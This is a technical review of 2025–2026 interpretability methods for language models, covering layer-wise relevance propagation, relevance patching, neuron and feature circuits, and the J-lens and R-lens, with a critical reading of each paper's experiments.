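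Accuracy also depends on the fraction of sentences kept. Keeping 5% lowered it to 66.8%, and the 77.2% figure is the best result from five settings. The calculation is slow because each token's backward pass takes about three times as long as generating the token.

### Changing the relevance during generation

Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP to change models' answers, by adjusting keys and values to shift relevance toward the image or audio tokens. This reduced hallucinations in several models. They ran controls to test whether the choice of tokens matters or whether any disturbance of similar size would help.

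They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether objects appeared in pictures, and varied which tokens the adjustment favored. All other settings stayed the same.

| Adjustment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raise the relevance of random tokens | 83.4% |
| Raise the relevance of all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Raise the relevance of tokens on the object | 92.1% |
| Lower the relevance of all image tokens | 82.7% |
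| Lower the relevance of tokens on the object | 79.8% |

In the controls, favoring random tokens did almost nothing, and lowering the object's relevance made the answers worse. So the gain depends on which tokens the method picks and whether it raises or lowers their relevance.

But the researchers describe the test set as questions about objects that are in the picture, so the right answer is always yes. An adjustment that made the model more willing to say yes would also score well. (The F1 scores they report are too low for such a set, so the actual mix of questions is unclear.) The main experiments included questions about absent objects and also showed improvements, which makes a pure bias toward yes unlikely. The researchers did not test the random and reversed adjustments in those experiments.

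A second analysis followed 100 individual questions. The image's share of the relevance rose by 0.121 on average in the 23 cases where the method corrected an answer, compared with 0.031 in the 11 cases where the answer stayed wrong. This fits the idea that answers improve when the model relies more on the image, though the correlation does not show that the original scores were accurate.

Before optimization, 27% of the image's relevance fell inside the box marking the object. Seven optimization steps raised this to 35%, close to the 37% reached when the method was given the object's location. The increase is notable because the method favors all image tokens equally. The initial 27% is harder to judge without knowing the size of the boxes. If they covered about a quarter of the image on average, spreading the relevance evenly would have put nearly as much inside them.

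Allouche and Keshet also argue that LRP conserves relevance, so their method can only move it between tokens. AttnLRP doesn't quite conserve relevance, because the amount lost at each softmax can change when the keys change. This doesn't affect the optimization, which converts the scores into shares that always add up to 1. But the image's share can rise without the text losing the same amount of relevance.

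Success at either task is only weak evidence that the scores are faithful. A detector can work even if its scores highlight the wrong tokens, as long as the scores differ between good and bad answers. An optimizer can work with any quantity that pushes the model in a helpful direction. Other methods, some of which only change how strongly the model attends to the image, achieve much of the same improvement. On the main test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best of them came within one percentage point of the relevance-based method's average accuracy.

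A stronger experiment would test whether the gains depend on LRP by replacing AttnLRP with gradient×input or raw attention weights and keeping everything else the same. If the gains disappeared, AttnLRP's scores would contain useful information that the simpler scores lack, but researchers would still need to check the size of each token's score by intervention.

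## From input tokens to heads, neurons and features (2025–2026)

The backward pass that scores a prompt's tokens also scores the components inside the model. LXT's software guide *Latent Feature Attribution* uses the example of a small chat model completing "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my". Part of the relevance lies on "cats" and "dogs" in the early layers, but nearly all of it lies on the last token in the late layers, because the model has already copied the necessary information to that position.

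Scores for inner components are in one way easier to test than scores for tokens, because an experimenter can overwrite the output of a single head without changing the prompt, while deleting a word leaves a broken sentence.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching measures a head's effect on the output using two prompts. Suppose the original is "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a ring to", where the expected next word is "Anna". In the contrasting prompt, Anna gives the ring, so the expected word is "Tom". The experimenter runs the model on the contrasting prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its stored value and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" falls from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of −2.

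Patching requires a separate forward pass for each component. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads in total and about 14,000 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so patching every neuron at one token position would take roughly 450,000 passes for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects at once. If a component's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, and $L$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

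$$(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It assumes that $L$ changes linearly as $a$ moves to $a'$, which holds for small changes, but patching often makes large ones.

In the earlier example, a SiLU neuron has an input of −2, an output of −0.24 and a slope of −0.09. If patching moves the input to 0, the output rises by 0.24. The gradient estimate of this change is 2 × −0.09 = −0.18, which has the wrong sign.

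### RelP: an LRP coefficient in place of the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference and replace the gradient. Relevance is an activation times a coefficient $\rho$, the derivative from the modified backward pass. Relevance patching, or RelP, uses it directly:

$$(a' - a)^\top \rho$$

The method requires as much computation as attribution patching. It uses LRP-0 for linear layers, a constant divisor for normalization, the identity rule for activation functions, and the half rule for the gated MLPs in Qwen2 and Gemma 2. In all the models, attention keeps its ordinary derivatives, so queries and keys still affect the scores.

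For a small enough edit, the gradient is right, and an LRP coefficient that differs from it is wrong. LRP can be more accurate than the gradient only when the edit is large. For the SiLU neuron above, the identity rule multiplies the change in input by the ratio of output to input, 0.12, and predicts that the output will rise by 0.24. This is exact because the edit moves the input to zero. If the edit moved the input to +2 instead, the output would rise by 2.0, but the gradient would predict a change of −0.36 and the identity rule a change of 0.48.

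Treating the divisor as a constant gives a clearer advantage in normalization. Suppose patching changes the vector (1, 7) to (7, 1). Both have a root mean square of 5, so the sum of the normalized numbers stays at 1.6 and the true effect on it is zero. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.15, because the first small steps from (1, 7) toward (7, 1) shorten the vector and the gradient extrapolates that shortening over the whole distance. With a constant divisor, the prediction is zero. Swapping one name for another probably changes the direction of the residual stream much more than its length, and in that case the constant divisor is a good approximation.

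The half rule is harder to justify here. If patching sets both factors of 2 × 3 to zero, the product falls by 6. The half rule predicts this correctly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 12. If patching sets only one factor to zero, the product still falls by 6, but now the gradient is correct and the half rule predicts a fall of 3.

Conservation applies to activations multiplied by their coefficients. RelP multiplies the coefficients by the change in activation between two prompts, so its scores are not shares of an output. In the small ReLU network from the first section, inputs of 1 and 2 give an output of 2. The coefficients are −1 and 1.5, and the relevances, −1 and 3, add up to the output. With (0, 1) as the contrasting input, the output is 1 and the RelP scores are +1 and −1.5. Their sum of −0.5 matches neither the original output of 2 nor the change in output of −1. A component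 with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much relevance it has.

### How closely RelP matches activation patching

The main experiment used 100 prompt pairs built from three sentence templates like the one about Tom and Anna. In each pair, the contrasting prompt swaps the giver and the recipient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated the true effects with each of the two estimates. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

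| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
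| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP does better than the plain gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gain is largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2, where the gradient is close to useless in the small and large models. Part of the problem is the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small works like an extension of the token embedding and which a straight line approximates badly. For attention outputs, the gradient already correlates at 0.88 or better in six of the eight models, so there is little room for improvement except in the remaining two, mainly GPT-2 large.

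The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, are worrying. RelP still beats the gradient, but its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the true effects. In all three model families tested at more than one size, the correlation for the residual stream falls as the models get larger. Most models of current interest have far more than 7 billion parameters, so I would not assume that the GPT-2 figures carry over to them.

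Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so these results support using RelP to find important components but give little information about the size of each effect. The results all come from one task, with one kind of contrasting prompt.

### Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it an awkward unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. It first computes how strongly each feature is present:

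$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets most entries of $f$ to zero. The SAE then adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. The sum never matches $x$ perfectly, so researchers keep the remainder as an "error node" to leave the model's computation unchanged.

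Because $f$ is a list of activations like any other, one can patch a feature, or estimate the effect of patching it. The features with the largest effects form a circuit. To test a circuit, an experimenter fixes everything outside it at its average value and measures how much of the behavior survives:

$$\frac{L(\text{circuit only}) - L(\text{all averaged})}{L(\text{full model}) - L(\text{all averaged})}$$

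If the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4 with the circuit alone, the score is 3/4. Researchers in this area call this ratio faithfulness. Completeness is the same ratio computed for the model without the circuit. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used existing SAEs, with 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Their baseline was Integrated Gradients, averaged over 10 steps between the two activations. RelP found equally faithful circuits with a single backward pass, and did somewhat better on neuron circuits and on feature circuits without the error nodes of attention and MLP blocks. About 100 features accounted for most of the behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of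 it.

Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance, so the features miss something the model relies on. No attribution method can fix that. The experiment is good evidence that RelP can replace a method that needs more compute in a very small model. It didn't test plain attribution patching, so it doesn't show how much better RelP is here.

### Neurons as the unit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are a better choice than the figure of 1,500 suggests, because earlier work counted the wrong numbers. That work used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the last matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead use the activations just before that matrix. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives the model a reason to store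 something meaningful in each one.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of agreement sentence, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs per kind. When they chose neurons with Integrated Gradients, the change of unit alone made circuits about 100 times smaller, though circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller. Replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

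Arora and colleagues' RelP differs slightly from the method in the table above. They developed their method at the same time and adopted the name. Their rules additionally hold the attention weights constant, and this alone may cause two papers that report "RelP" results to disagree. They also reverse the activation difference, subtracting the contrasting activation from the original, so a positive score marks a neuron that supports the original answer.

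They also ran a version without contrasting prompts, which is useful because for many behaviors nobody knows what the contrasting prompt should be. This version multiplies the coefficient by the activation itself, which gives ordinary relevance, the quantity their rules conserve. RelP again needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients.

The advantage disappears on a second benchmark, which scores circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs by how far their faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. Lower scores are better. The table shows results for Llama 3.1.

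| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients on inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP's average on this benchmark only ties with the plain gradient's, though Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. The RelP row is also the best of several variants. Their agreement experiments compare RelP with Integrated Gradients but not with the plain gradient, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the LRP rules and how much from avoiding a noisy average.

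The most convincing part is a case study, because it ends in interventions. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced relevance from the sum of the top five logits and kept every neuron that had at least 0.5% of it, except for 12 they excluded by hand, which left 257. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

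The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. RelP is suited to finding such neurons, and here it found them among hundreds of thousands, but the researchers sorted them into groups themselves.

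### Choosing heads for function vectors

When a prompt contains an instruction such as "Find the antonym", some attention heads carry a representation of the task to the last token. To build a function vector, one chooses these heads, averages each head's output over many such prompts, and sums the averages. If one adds this vector to the model's activations while it processes a word with no instruction, the model performs the task.

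The standard way to choose heads is patching. For each head, an experimenter inserts its average output into a prompt whose instruction has been replaced with unrelated text, and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, tried AttnLRP instead. They marked by hand the words that define each task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and added up the positive relevance of each head's attention from the last token to those words. This requires relevance for the attention weights themselves, which AttnLRP provides but rules that treat those weights as constants do not.

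The comparison used the top 20 heads from each method on more than 40 tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The heads that LRP chose gave higher accuracy on all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points. LRP was also much faster, processing an average of 1,339 samples a minute on one GPU, compared with 3 for patching. Inserting each head's average back at its own location, instead of adding one combined vector at a single layer, gave a separate gain of up to 15.6 points.

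Unlike the gain in speed, the gain in accuracy appears only when one set of heads has to serve every task. When each task gets its own heads, patching is about as accurate as LRP. With a single set, tasks such as translation and capitalization worked only with the heads that LRP chose, perhaps because averaging patching effects over all tasks gives low scores to heads that only a few tasks need.

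The comparison also gives LRP information that the patching method doesn't receive, namely which words define the task. A fairer control would use the plain gradient, or just the attention weights, at the same marked words. The two methods selected mostly different heads, and both sets worked to some degree, so a head's absence from one list is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it for the task.

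### Neurons for particular languages

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons that a model needs for one language but not others. Earlier methods, such as LAPE, picked neurons that are often active on text in a language. Le and Li started from relevance instead because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

They computed the relevance of every MLP neuron in LLaMA2-7B over many English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts. For each neuron and language, they then calculated the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few texts produce extreme relevances and the rest stay near the average:

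$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $R$ is the neuron's relevance on a text, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Each language's set consists of the neurons with a high value for that language and low values for the others. Each set was tested by fixing its neurons at zero and running a multiple-choice test in every language. The table gives accuracy in percent. The selectivity score combines how far the target language's accuracy falls with how much of the accuracy loss is confined to that language.

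| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Random, same number | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| Random, same number | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

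Le and Li's results for Chinese contradict their claim that CRANE consistently beats both LAPE and random choice. Zeroing the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, about half as much as zeroing random neurons, and it hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. Zeroing the English set reduced English and Vietnamese accuracy by about a quarter each. The Vietnamese set does look selective, although zeroing it also greatly reduced English accuracy. All three tests offer four options, so guessing scores 25%, and several of the lower scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

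The best result comes from the chat version of the model. Le and Li zeroed the same Vietnamese neurons there without searching again, and accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7% in Vietnamese but by only 3 points in English and 2 in Chinese. On open-ended questions graded by another language model, the pattern was the reverse of the base model's. The Chinese set worked well, and zeroing the Vietnamese set damaged English and Chinese answers more than Vietnamese ones.

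LAPE's sets had almost no effect on any of the tests, so relevance seems to find neurons that matter. It is much less clear whether those neurons matter specifically for one language. Le and Li also changed both the quantity they measured and the statistic they applied to it. Computing the kurtosis of plain activations would show which change made the difference.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

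*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method, LTP, which needs no contrasting prompt. LTP starts from the unembedding column of the token to be explained and carries this vector down through the layers. At each layer, it computes which direction in the residual stream would have led to the target. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point.

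LTP is closer to LRP than its name suggests. Its direction corresponds to LRP's coefficient, and its dot product to relevance. It uses the constant divisor for normalization, the identity rule for SiLU, and AttnLRP's rule for softmax. Adjustable weights set how much of the target goes through each path. By default, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, while the MLP's two factors get half each. AttnLRP's repeated halving gives the same fractions, so with its default weights LTP appears to compute the same coefficients as AttnLRP.

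The results are therefore best read as another test of AttnLRP's rules, and the main comparisons include neither AttnLRP nor RelP. The test zeroes the highest-scoring components and records the probability of the right answer, then repeats the measurement with only those components kept. The score is the gap between the two results, averaged over the number of components. On a set of factual prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 123.5 with LTP, 81.4 with attribution patching and 92.8 when the heads were ranked by the size of their activations. (Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer raises its probability.) On the indirect-object task, ranking by activation size scored highest, at 92.9, against 86.9 for LTP and 84.4 for attribution patching.

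For input tokens, LTP had its largest lead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It scored 30.2 there, compared with 11.9 for the best rival. On reading comprehension it was only slightly ahead of average attention weights, 74.8 to 72.4. Its speed is a firmer advantage, since the reading-comprehension run took 129 seconds with LTP and about an hour and a half with activation patching.

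Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching for all 1,024 heads on 200 indirect-object prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of the heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two methods agreed on the sign of every effect. The Pearson correlations in the RelP table also depend mainly on the few components with large effects.

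When Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights on the two kinds of route, token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the target going through the routes that carry content (the values and the ungated factor of the MLP). Scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20%, with most of the target going through queries, keys and gates. If this holds up, the best LRP rules for explaining a prompt are not the best ones for finding components, and holding the attention weights constant, as Arora and colleagues do, would be a poor choice for finding components. But these percentages come from one set of factual prompts, and the neuron circuits did well with constant attention weights. Jantsch and colleagues chose an even split between the two kinds of route as the default, and report that further tests on other tasks supported it.

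### What patching one component at a time can miss

Most of these studies judge success by agreement with activation patching, which measures the real effect of only one particular edit.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit, and a later head B adds nothing but would supply the same 3 if A's contribution were missing. Overwriting A's output with zero leaves the logit unchanged, so patching gives A an effect of zero. LRP gives A a relevance of 3 because A added 3 in the actual run. A benchmark based on patching counts this as an error by LRP. I think both scores are correct, because patching measures whether removing A would change the output, while LRP measures where the output came from. Someone who wants to switch a behavior off needs to know about the backup head B, which neither score reveals.

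Interactions make attribution difficult even without backups. In the small ReLU network, moving the first input from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and moving the second from 2 to 1 lowers it by 1.5, but moving both lowers it by 1. No single score per input can reproduce all three changes. Pham and colleagues suggest that interactions explain why the heads they selected with LRP outperformed those selected by patching, which tests each head in isolation. They did not test this explanation. LTP drops interaction terms by design, and Jantsch and colleagues expect it to do worse where components depend strongly on each other. They also note that explaining a logit can miss heads that work by suppressing competing answers.

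Circuit tests handle both problems better because they remove or keep many components together. For the same reason, an effect on the whole circuit provides little information about any one component.

Finally, a component's measured effect depends on the contrasting input. "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" calls for "is", so patching activations between these prompts identifies the components that track grammatical number. A component that signals an upcoming verb behaves the same on both prompts and scores zero, although the model could not produce "are" without it. Replacing activations with zero gives that component credit again, but the later layers then receive a vector that may never have occurred in training. Average activations are less disruptive, but they depend on which texts are averaged. Le and Li's results from zeroing neurons are open to the same doubt, since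 some of the lost accuracy may come from the disruption itself rather than from losing a language.

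## Directions that stand for words: the J-lens and the R-lens (2026)

To complete "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", a model has to identify Japan before it can answer "Tokyo", yet "Japan" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. RelP can find the neurons and heads that matter for the answer, but it doesn't name the concept they carry. A lens is meant to do that by giving every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer, then listing the tokens whose directions best match an activation. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains that this might work because layers pass information through the residual stream, so the result of an intermediate step has to appear there, probably as a direction.

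The oldest method of this kind, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding, as if the model ended at that layer. This works well near the output, but earlier layers don't use the same coordinates as the last one, so the logit lens often lists unrelated words there.

### Building the J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how the coordinates change between layers. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives showing how a small change in each number of one vector changes each number of another. The first vector here is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The second is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The J-lens averages these tables over pairs of positions and over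 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

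The top of the list contains the words that the activation would tend to make the model output, now or later, on average across many contexts.

Take a model whose residual stream has only two numbers, and ignore the normalization. The unembedding direction is (1, 0) for "sushi" and (0, 1) for "Japan". Suppose that raising the first number by 1 at an early layer raises the final numbers by 1 and 2, and that raising the second number by 1 raises only the second final number, by 1. Then

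$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens gives the activation (3, 0) a score of 3 for "sushi" and 0 for "Japan". Multiplying by $J$ turns the activation into (3, 6), so the J-lens ranks "Japan" first.

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the token directions. In the example, the direction for "Japan" is (2, 1), and its dot product with (3, 0) is again 6. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) also includes the learned gains of the final normalization, which multiply each component by its own constant. In Gemma 4 31B, these gains shrink some directions about 30 times more than others, so leaving them out makes directions with little effect on the logits look dominant.

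Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, as well as to reduce noise. On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model is using the concept in that particular case. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They compare such representations with the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but the lens doesn't depend on that comparison.

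The directions can also be used to edit activations, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the formulas. If $d$ is a token direction scaled to length 1, then $h + \alpha d$ strengthens the concept by $\alpha$, and $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ removes it. Removing "Japan" from (3, 0) leaves (0.6, −1.2), which has a J-lens score of zero for "Japan". The score for "sushi" also falls, from 3 to 0.6, because the two directions overlap.

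### Why early readouts are noisy

Most J-lens readouts are uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. Early layers mainly process the input tokens, so they may contain nothing for the lens to read. But the matrix is also least reliable at those layers, because it has to summarize everything the rest of the network does.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as a linear approximation of the network's later layers. If the activations $h$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and $f(h)$ is the resulting output, averaged over later positions, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein gives

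$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear prediction of the output. For example, the derivative of $f(h) = h^3$ is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is always close to +1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the least-squares slope is about 1. Using the average derivative as the slope would then predict an output of about 3 at $h = 1$, where the real output is 1.

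The lens has two sources of error. It approximates a curved function with a straight line, and for activations that aren't Gaussian, the average derivative doesn't give the best straight-line fit. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Their account doesn't need that assumption. For any direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of the averaged response as a product:

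$$\lVert J v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final vector, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. A direction that changes an output by +4 in one context and −4 in another has a large effect in both, but its average effect is zero, while a direction that adds 2 in both has an average effect of 2.

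Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables. When they varied how long each variable persisted, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order. The tests used only toy models, but the formula is exact. It explains which directions survive averaging, though a surviving direction may account for little of the activation.

The choice of positions also adds noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the layers and positions where an expected concept reached the top ten. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though not for two-step questions. Keeping only 1% of the pairs lowered the average to 16.5. Some of the noise in the J-lens is therefore unrelated to how the backward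 pass treats each operation, which is what LRP changes.

### The R-lens's modified backward pass

The R-lens was introduced in August 2026 in a forum post that was not peer reviewed. It keeps the J-lens formula but uses LRP rules when computing the derivatives. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the backward pass moves through the layers, and hoped the rules would reduce them. The forward pass doesn't change, so both lenses read the same activations.

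| Operation | Backward pass in the R-lens |
|---|---|
| Linear layers | Ordinary gradient, the same as LRP-0 |
| Normalization of the residual stream | Constant divisor |
| SiLU or GELU | Identity rule |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half rule |
| Attention, including any normalization of queries and keys | Ordinary gradient |

The original RelP uses the same rules and also leaves attention unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tried freezing the attention weights with the J-lens and found that it made little qualitative difference, although they didn't combine it with the other LRP rules.

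The effect of the LRP rules is easiest to see in an MLP. With ordinary gradients, the normalization before the MLP makes the MLP's derivative along the activation's own direction zero, so multiplying the Jacobian of this layer step by the activation from the same prompt returns only the activation. With the LRP rules, the same multiplication returns the activation plus the whole MLP output, apart from biases. In a model without attention or biases, repeating this at every layer would reproduce the final residual-stream vector exactly.

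### What averaging does to a relevance score

That exact match requires the activation and the coefficients to come from the same prompt, as they do in an ordinary relevance score. The R-lens multiplies an activation from one prompt by coefficients averaged over other prompts, so its scores do not divide up any particular logit.

Suppose one component of an activation is 4 on the first prompt, with a coefficient of 0.5, and 2 on the second, with a coefficient of 1.5. Its relevance is its value times the coefficient, which gives 2 and 3. The average coefficient is 1, so a lens score based on it would be 4 and 2, which reverses the order of the prompts. The two methods also differ in their target, since relevance is computed for one logit at one position, while the lens averages over all later positions.

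Averaging LRP coefficients doesn't always give a better approximation than averaging derivatives, either. For $f(h) = h^3$, the identity rule uses the ratio $h^3/h = h^2$, which averages about 1 in both cases above. That is the best slope when $h$ stays close to +1 or −1, but for Gaussian activations the best slope is 3, which is the average of the ordinary derivative. So experiments are needed to establish whether the R-lens approximates a real model better.

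The identity rule replaces SiLU's slope, which can change sign between contexts, with a ratio that always keeps the same sign. The LRP coefficients may therefore agree more across contexts, so less of the signal would cancel in the average. Computing Ostrow and colleagues' measure of context consistency with the LRP rules in place would test this.

### Extra settings for mixture-of-experts models

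In mixture-of-experts models, the R-lens applies the MLP rules to each expert, which is itself an MLP, and treats the router's weights as constants, so no credit passes through the router. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The developers multiply this expert's part of the backward pass by a constant. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the model card, reports that they tried several values and chose 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because it gave the best readouts. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they released a lens that uses only the rules for dense models, which have no separate experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also mixes several copies of the residual stream, and its R-lens treats the mixing coefficients as constants.

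Nothing in LRP justifies the factor of 4. If a shared expert contributes 2 to a sum and the other experts contribute 3, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 5 into 2 and 3. With the extra factor, the shares become 8 and 3, which add up to 11 instead of 5. The factor is best treated as a tuning parameter. If the developers tuned it on the evaluation questions, the results for these two models are biased toward the R-lens, since the J-lens has no such parameter.

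### Five kinds of hidden concept

The developers tested whether each lens could find a concept that the model probably uses but the prompt doesn't state. They recorded how often the expected word was among the lens's top ten at each layer.

| Test | Example | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | The color of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Other languages | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
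| Association | Strangers whisper and take out their phones when a woman goes shopping | fame |
| Misspelling | resturant | restaurant |
| Rhyme | The first line of a couplet, about a wagging tail in the fog | dog |

The two-step and language tests included only questions that the model answered correctly. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. On every other model, it found more of the expected words, both in the first half of the layers and overall. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token.

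The released lenses suggest that depth isn't the main factor in the lead, although the lead should grow with depth if errors build up from layer to layer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, while the dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen models have 64. The 4-billion and 9-billion Qwen models each have 32 layers, but the R-lens apparently helped only on the larger one. Model width, architecture and the tuned settings could all contribute to the pattern.

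In the sushi prompt, the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not list it until layer 14. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never listed the corrected word. These are selected examples, but the R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers overall.

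The developers fitted each lens on only 25 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the original J-lens. The sample was probably small because computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each number in the final vector, or 5,120 passes for the 27-billion-parameter models. Both lenses used the same prompts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But if ordinary gradients vary more between contexts than LRP coefficients do, the J-lens would gain more from a larger sample, and the R-lens's lead might shrink.

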